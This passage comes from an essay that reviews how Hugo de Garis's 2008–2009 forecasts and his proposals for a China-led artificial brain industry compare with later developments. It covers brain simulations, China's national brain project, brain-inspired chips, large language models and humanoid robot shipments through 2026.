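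The authors also had a stake in the field. Arel's DeSTIN is the abstract's example of an emergentist architecture, and Goertzel's OpenCog is a hybrid, the class that receives the most attention. De Garis and Goertzel edited the issue in which the survey appeared. This doesn't make the descriptions wrong, and a more self-serving survey would probably not have concluded that nobody knew whether the approach would work. But the survey's focus on hybrids is weak evidence that they were the most promising class.

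Later developments support that doubt. The leading AI systems of 2026 are large trained neural networks, so they are closest to the emergentist class. They learned from far more data than DeSTIN did, and their designs draw little on brain anatomy. *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021) notes that many projects to build AGI started around 2015, as deep learning made steady progress, and counts at least 72 such projects at the end of 2020.

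Other researchers used the survey mainly as a reference. Duch lists it among reviews of cognitive architectures. According to ModelDB, a computational neuroscience database, Chris Eliasmith's group cited de Garis and colleagues in a 2012 paper in *Science*. That paper presented Spaun, a model with 2.5 million simulated neurons that could recognise handwritten digits, remember lists and write its answers with a simulated arm. Spaun partly joined the two halves of the survey by combining spiking neurons with a cognitive architecture.

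Goertzel (2014), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, revises the classification by keeping the symbolic, emergentist and hybrid classes and adding a "universalist" one for designs derived from mathematical theories of ideal intelligence. He acknowledges that measures of partial progress towards AGI remain controversial, and the 2010 survey also lacks an accepted measure. Interest had shifted again by 2020, when the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (2020) covered the consequences of such projects as well as their designs.

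### What became of the simulations

Markram promised in 2009 to build a simulated human brain within ten years. The European Commission later awarded 1 billion euros to his larger Human Brain Project, and Scientific American reported him as saying again that a realistic simulation was possible within ten years. When the original ten years were up, Orbiter found that he had not succeeded. *Generative Models of Brain Dynamics* (2021) described Blue Brain as still far from including the full wiring of a mouse's brain, let alone a human one. The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 and Blue Brain in December 2024.

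IBM turned from simulating cortex to designing chips. *Compass* (Preissl, Wong and colleagues, 2012) describes a simulator built for TrueNorth, IBM's planned brain-inspired chip. The military programme had aimed for a million neurons and 10 billion synapses per chip. TrueNorth, which IBM unveiled in 2014, had a million neurons but only 256 million synapses.

Modha had also forecast that a human-scale simulation close to real time might become possible in 2019, and said it would require 1,000 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ calculations a second). The cat-scale simulation covered 4.5% of the human cortex and ran 83 times slower than real time on a 0.5-petaflop computer. Scaling up gives 0.5 × 83 ÷ 0.045, or about 920 petaflops, which is close to Modha's figure.

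The first supercomputer officially rated at that speed appeared in 2022, three years late, but *CORTEX* (2024) reports that nobody had yet simulated a whole human-scale brain with cortex, cerebellum and thalamus. One reason is that memory size and the rate at which data can move through the machine limit these simulations more than raw speed does, according to *Digital Twin Brain* (2023), from a Chinese project. IBM's four runs had also suggested that memory was the limit, since they all used between 16 and 19 bytes per synapse and the size of the model therefore grew almost in proportion to the memory available.

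Researchers have built large simulations of parts of the brain. *CORTEX* lists a layered model of the cerebral cortex with 5 billion neurons and a human-scale cerebellum with 68 billion, both run on Japan's K computer. These models, like IBM's, use simplified neurons. In November 2025 the Allen Institute in Seattle and Japanese collaborators announced a simulation of a whole mouse cortex with almost 10 million detailed, branching neurons, about a thousand times as many as in Blue Brain's column.

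The stated purpose of such work has also become more modest. In *The scientific case for brain simulations*, Einevoll, Destexhe and colleagues (2019) argue for a set of simulators at different levels of biological detail, so that researchers can choose one to suit their question. *Bridging Brains and Machines* describes large simulations mainly as a way to test hypotheses about the brain and, eventually, to plan treatment by modelling individual patients.

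## The forecast that China would lead in brain-building

De Garis hoped his project would start a new industry. The October 2008 progress report ends with a section on research policy, in which he argued that China had been catching up with the West for decades and should now start to lead by dominating the artificial brain industry. He thought China could do this because it had a huge population and an economy growing, by his figure, three times as fast as that of the United States.

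### Predictions and proposals

De Garis made two forecasts alongside the advice he and his colleagues gave. He expected artificial brains to be the world's biggest industry by about 2030, because everyone would spend heavily on a home robot intelligent enough to babysit, walk the dog and wash the dishes. He also expected other countries to copy China quickly, so that most leading high-tech nations would soon have their own brain-building projects.

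De Garis also advised China to set up artificial brain laboratories in universities across the country, give some of them provincial and then national "key lab" status, and found a national association. Within 5 to 10 years, he wrote, it should create a Chinese Artificial Brain Administration (CABA), an agency like NASA with thousands of scientists and engineers who would build brains for Chinese industry. Strictly speaking, he was recommending that China try to lead rather than predicting that it would, although he assumed its success when he forecast what other countries would do.

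He was inconsistent about how sure he was. Elsewhere, the same report says that home robots "may become" the largest industry, or will "probably" be the largest by 2030. According to the conference note in *The China Brain Project and the future of industry*, he expected this in 20 to 30 years, which from March 2009 means between 2029 and 2039.

The argument from population is also weaker than it looks. De Garis wrote that copying the human brain, with its 100 billion neurons, would take large numbers of Chinese "brain workers", but his own project did not copy the brain. A large workforce would still have helped to prepare and connect the project's modules, though it helps much less when a computer learns the whole network from data.

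De Garis reported plans to persuade the ministers of education and of science and technology to back a 20-year strategy, with the support of "the most powerful people in China in artificial intelligence". No record of the ministers' response has surfaced. The 2009 blog post reminded one reader, David Crookes, of a book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck from the 1980s, when Japan was the rising power expected to build the first thinking computers. The comparison is a fair warning, because Japan also had a long record of catching up.

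### Goertzel's assessment in 2009

Goertzel spent four weeks in China in the summer of 2009, partly to check de Garis's stories about the country's potential. He came back with a "gut feel" that de Garis was probably right, provided a moderate number of Western and Chinese researchers took up the opportunity.

Goertzel saw several advantages in China. Its economy was still growing during a global recession, skilled labour was cheap, and students learned advanced mathematics and algorithm theory very well. China had never had an "AI winter", a period when funders lose faith in the field, so officials treated AI like any other advanced technology. If the central government decided it wanted AGI, it could move a lot of money quickly.

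He also saw serious weaknesses. Degrees were narrow, but AGI draws on neuroscience, psychology and philosophy as well as computer science. China had excellent programmers but little experience managing complex software projects. In many workplaces, people did not feel free to share new ideas or criticise those of higher status. Restrictions on travel and the internet cut researchers off from colleagues abroad, and most people in China could not read the blog Goertzel was writing on.

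He therefore concluded that China could overtake other nations provided it attracted enough foreign AGI experts. They would bring the missing management skills and international contacts, and he thought a foreigner could get away with "shaking things up" more than a Chinese colleague could. But salaries were low by international standards, spouses would struggle to find work, and some researchers would dislike the political system or fear for their careers. Goertzel thought universities could overcome these problems by making clear offers and keeping to them. He predicted that if China failed to take the lead, it would be because it had failed to recruit and keep foreigners.

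Goertzel was not a neutral observer. He worked with de Garis, was talking to Chinese universities about funding for AGI, and was considering spending at least a semester a year in China. The people he said China most needed were people like himself. But he was open about this, and he also mentioned the censorship and low pay, which someone who only wanted to flatter his hosts would probably have left out.

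He was not worried that a Chinese lead would put AGI in the hands of one state, because he wanted researchers everywhere to publish their code and work closely with colleagues abroad. He conceded that expertise would still build up in China and that nothing could guarantee safety. The concession matters because a government with more experts and computers than anyone else could do more with the same public code.

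### The 2016 national brain project

China eventually started a national brain project, but not the one de Garis had proposed. The legislature approved it in March 2016 as a 15-year programme. *China AI-Brain Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2020), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the project's plan as a body with two wings. The body is basic research on how the brain produces cognition. One wing is the diagnosis and treatment of brain disease, and the other is brain-inspired computing, together with devices that connect brains to computers.

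The neuroscientist Pu Muming and other leaders of the field wanted to map neural circuits at a scale between single cells and whole brain regions. They hoped these maps would lead to AI that learns from less data and handles many kinds of tasks. This approach is much closer to the brain simulations in the 2010 survey than to a robot run by thousands of evolved modules.

There is no evidence that de Garis influenced the project. The State Council, China's cabinet, put brain science and cognition among its top eight topics for basic research in February 2006, about three months before he is said to have started full-time at Wuhan. Hannas and Chang (2021), in *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project*, mention him only in a footnote on the history of AI research in Xiamen. They credit him with building China's first "artificial brain", but they cite Wikipedia, and the reports from his own project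 don't support this.

Several other countries did start large brain projects, as he had forecast, but China did not lead the way. The United States and the European Union both began theirs in 2013. In their review of the Chinese papers, Hannas and colleagues show that Chinese neuroscientists cited foreign programmes in 2016 to argue for a bigger one at home. Pu and two co-authors did point out that a Chinese pilot project to map brain connections, launched in 2012, had come before similar work abroad. These were mainly neuroscience programmes rather than attempts to build brains for robots.

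The proposal for university laboratories fared better. By 2020, Hannas and colleagues counted 30 Chinese institutes that focused mainly on brain-inspired AI, brain mapping or brain-computer interfaces. One was the laboratory at Xiamen, founded in 2009. In 2020 it was still called the Fujian Key Laboratory, after the province, which suggests it had not won the national status de Garis had hoped for. The quality of its staff nevertheless impressed Hannas and Chang.

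Nothing like CABA had appeared by 2018, the end of de Garis's 10-year window. The nearest equivalent is probably the Center for Excellence in Brain Science and Intelligence Technology, which Pu directs. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) describes it as an umbrella for 39 research institutions in 15 places. It coordinates science but has no mission to supply artificial brains to an industry.

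### How strong Chinese brain-inspired AI is

All neural networks are loosely modeled on the brain, so the label "brain-inspired" could apply to any of them. In their 2020 study, Hannas and colleagues reserve the strong sense of the term for models that reproduce the computations of real neurons. This sense excludes both mainstream deep learning and de Garis's evolved modules.

By this measure Chinese research grew quickly. The Georgetown team searched a database of Chinese journals and found 8 papers on brain-inspired AI in 2010, 58 in 2015 and 112 in 2019. The jump to 102 in 2016 coincided with the new national project. But some of the growth may have come from relabelling existing work. Jennifer Wang, a computational neuroscientist who assessed the programme for the study, wrote that provincial institutes were happy to take the extra money in 2016 and carry on with what they were already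 doing. She also described a core of researchers who were serious about the subject.

The results were less impressive than the number of institutes. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' brain-mapping project had a budget of 600 million RMB over ten years. In 2020, the neuroscientist Christof Koch told the Georgetown team that the project had so far brought "only modest new scientific insights".

The team also surveyed Chinese scientists. About three quarters of respondents expected brain-inspired AI to lead to AGI someday. As obstacles to China's AI programme, 92% cited inadequate basic research and only 16% cited funding. These percentages are rough, because only 49 of nearly 850 scientists completed the survey, which ran during the Spring Festival and the first weeks of the COVID-19 outbreak.

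China has a stronger claim to lead in brain-like computers, which use chips that imitate networks of spiking neurons. In 2019 a team at Tsinghua University announced Tianjic, a chip that can run both these networks and ordinary artificial ones. In 2020 Zhejiang University and a nearby laboratory introduced the Darwin Mouse, built from 792 chips, which Hannas and colleagues call the world's largest computer of its kind at the time. In August 2025 Zhejiang University introduced the Darwin Monkey, which has more than 2 billion artificial neurons, compared with 1.15 billion in a machine the American company Intel built in 2024.

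Fudan University in Shanghai has gone further in simulation. In 2022 its researchers described a Digital Twin Brain with up to 86 billion simulated neurons, about as many as a human brain has, which they fitted to brain scans. *CORTEX* later found no simulation of a whole human-scale brain, so it either missed the Fudan model or did not count it as one.

These machines are the best evidence that China could lead in copying the brain, but they lead only in size, and none has become the standard way to control a robot.

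### Mainstream AI

China's greatest success in AI has come from large networks trained on huge amounts of data. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Its plan discusses brain-inspired computing at length, but Chinese technology companies put much of their effort into large language models. In 2021 Baidu helped launch one with 260 billion parameters, the numbers that a network learns in training. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek's success made observers abroad rethink China's position. By late 2026 the best models with freely downloadable weights were Chinese, though they were some months behind the strongest American models.

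This does not confirm de Garis's forecast, because he predicted the rise of a different technology. The two technologies do overlap in places. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence is on Georgetown's 2022 list of brain-inspired institutes, yet its best-known product then was Wudao 2.0, a large model similar to OpenAI's GPT-3. A count of "brain-inspired" institutes therefore includes some mainstream work. The two cannot be compared by budget either. Hannas told The Washington Times (2025) that nobody knows the exact spending, although state funding plans for 2024 and 2025 cover both large models and several brain-inspired approaches.

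Goertzel's forecast held up somewhat better, because his list of advantages was not tied to one kind of AI. The mathematical training and state backing he described were real strengths. However, his condition that foreigners come to China in large numbers looks too strict. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* concludes that foreign support is important to Chinese AI but "not the main driver". Much of the international experience came from Chinese researchers who had spent time abroad, as 86% of those in the Georgetown survey had. Zhu Songchun, who heads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, returned from a professorship in Los Angeles. China came close to the front without the influx Goertzel thought essential, but it has not clearly taken the lead, so his prediction has not quite failed.

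### Robots

China makes most of the world's humanoid robots. *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), a report for the Mercator Institute for China Studies, puts its output in 2025 at 12,800, about 90% of the world total. According to figures from the market researcher IDC, cited in Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026), nearly 25,000 were shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026, over five times as many as a year earlier, and China accounted for 77.9% of them.

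Koetsier (2026) gets a much higher share from the same data in *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share*. The lower figure probably counts robots sold in China, while the higher one counts robots made by Chinese companies. The 8,600 robots from the company AgiBot are 45% of China's 19,000, which matches Gasgoo's figure for AgiBot's share of the *domestic* market.

Other counts for the same six months vary widely, but all show China far ahead. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide totals of 19,100 and 22,000 from two research firms, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 from Chinese makers alone. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report a higher figure from another Chinese industry body. The firms may define a humanoid or a shipment differently, and industry bodies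 have a reason to report high numbers.

Few of these robots do what de Garis had in mind, such as babysitting. In 2025 they went mainly to training centres, research laboratories, warehouses and factories. The founder of UBTech, a leading Chinese maker, said that humanoids in Chinese factories were only half as efficient as people. Chang and colleagues add that the robots in impressive videos of dancing and kickboxing are mostly following a stored program or a human operator. The home robots that sell in large numbers are vacuum cleaners, and Chinese brands lead that market too.

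The industry is also still tiny. Even if Chinese makers did ship 40,000 humanoids in six months, at 500,000 yuan each, the top of the usual price range for industrial models, sales would be about €5 billion a year. The world's carmakers sell about €2 trillion worth of vehicles a year. At the past year's rate of growth, humanoids would need another three and a half years to catch up, provided prices did not fall. But Chang and colleagues think that costs must drop by at least half before the robots make commercial sense. De Garis's forecast for "about 2030" is very unlikely to come true on time.

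One of de Garis's proposals does have a modern counterpart. In *China's Embodied AI*, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) trace a series of state plans since 2023 for AI that acts through robots and other machines. In November 2023, the industry ministry called for a humanoid robot "brain" based on large AI models. In 2025, the city of Beijing planned to deploy some 10,000 intelligent robots and build a local industry worth 100 billion yuan. De Garis would have welcomed state support for robot brains on this scale, although it comes from many ministries and cities instead of one agency, and the brains are trained by mainstream methods.

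The reasons for it have changed as well. De Garis thought China's large population would help it build robots, whereas robots now appeal to Chinese leaders partly because the workforce is shrinking.

De Garis wanted China to dominate the brains of the world's robots, but the brain is also the part in which China is weakest. So far its companies dominate the bodies, making most of the parts at low cost with help from the supply chain for electric cars. As of April 2026, most of the leading humanoid makers relied on chips and software from the American company Nvidia. Chang and colleagues found that Chinese teams were making progress on models that turn what a robot sees and hears into movement, but still looked to American research for breakthroughs.
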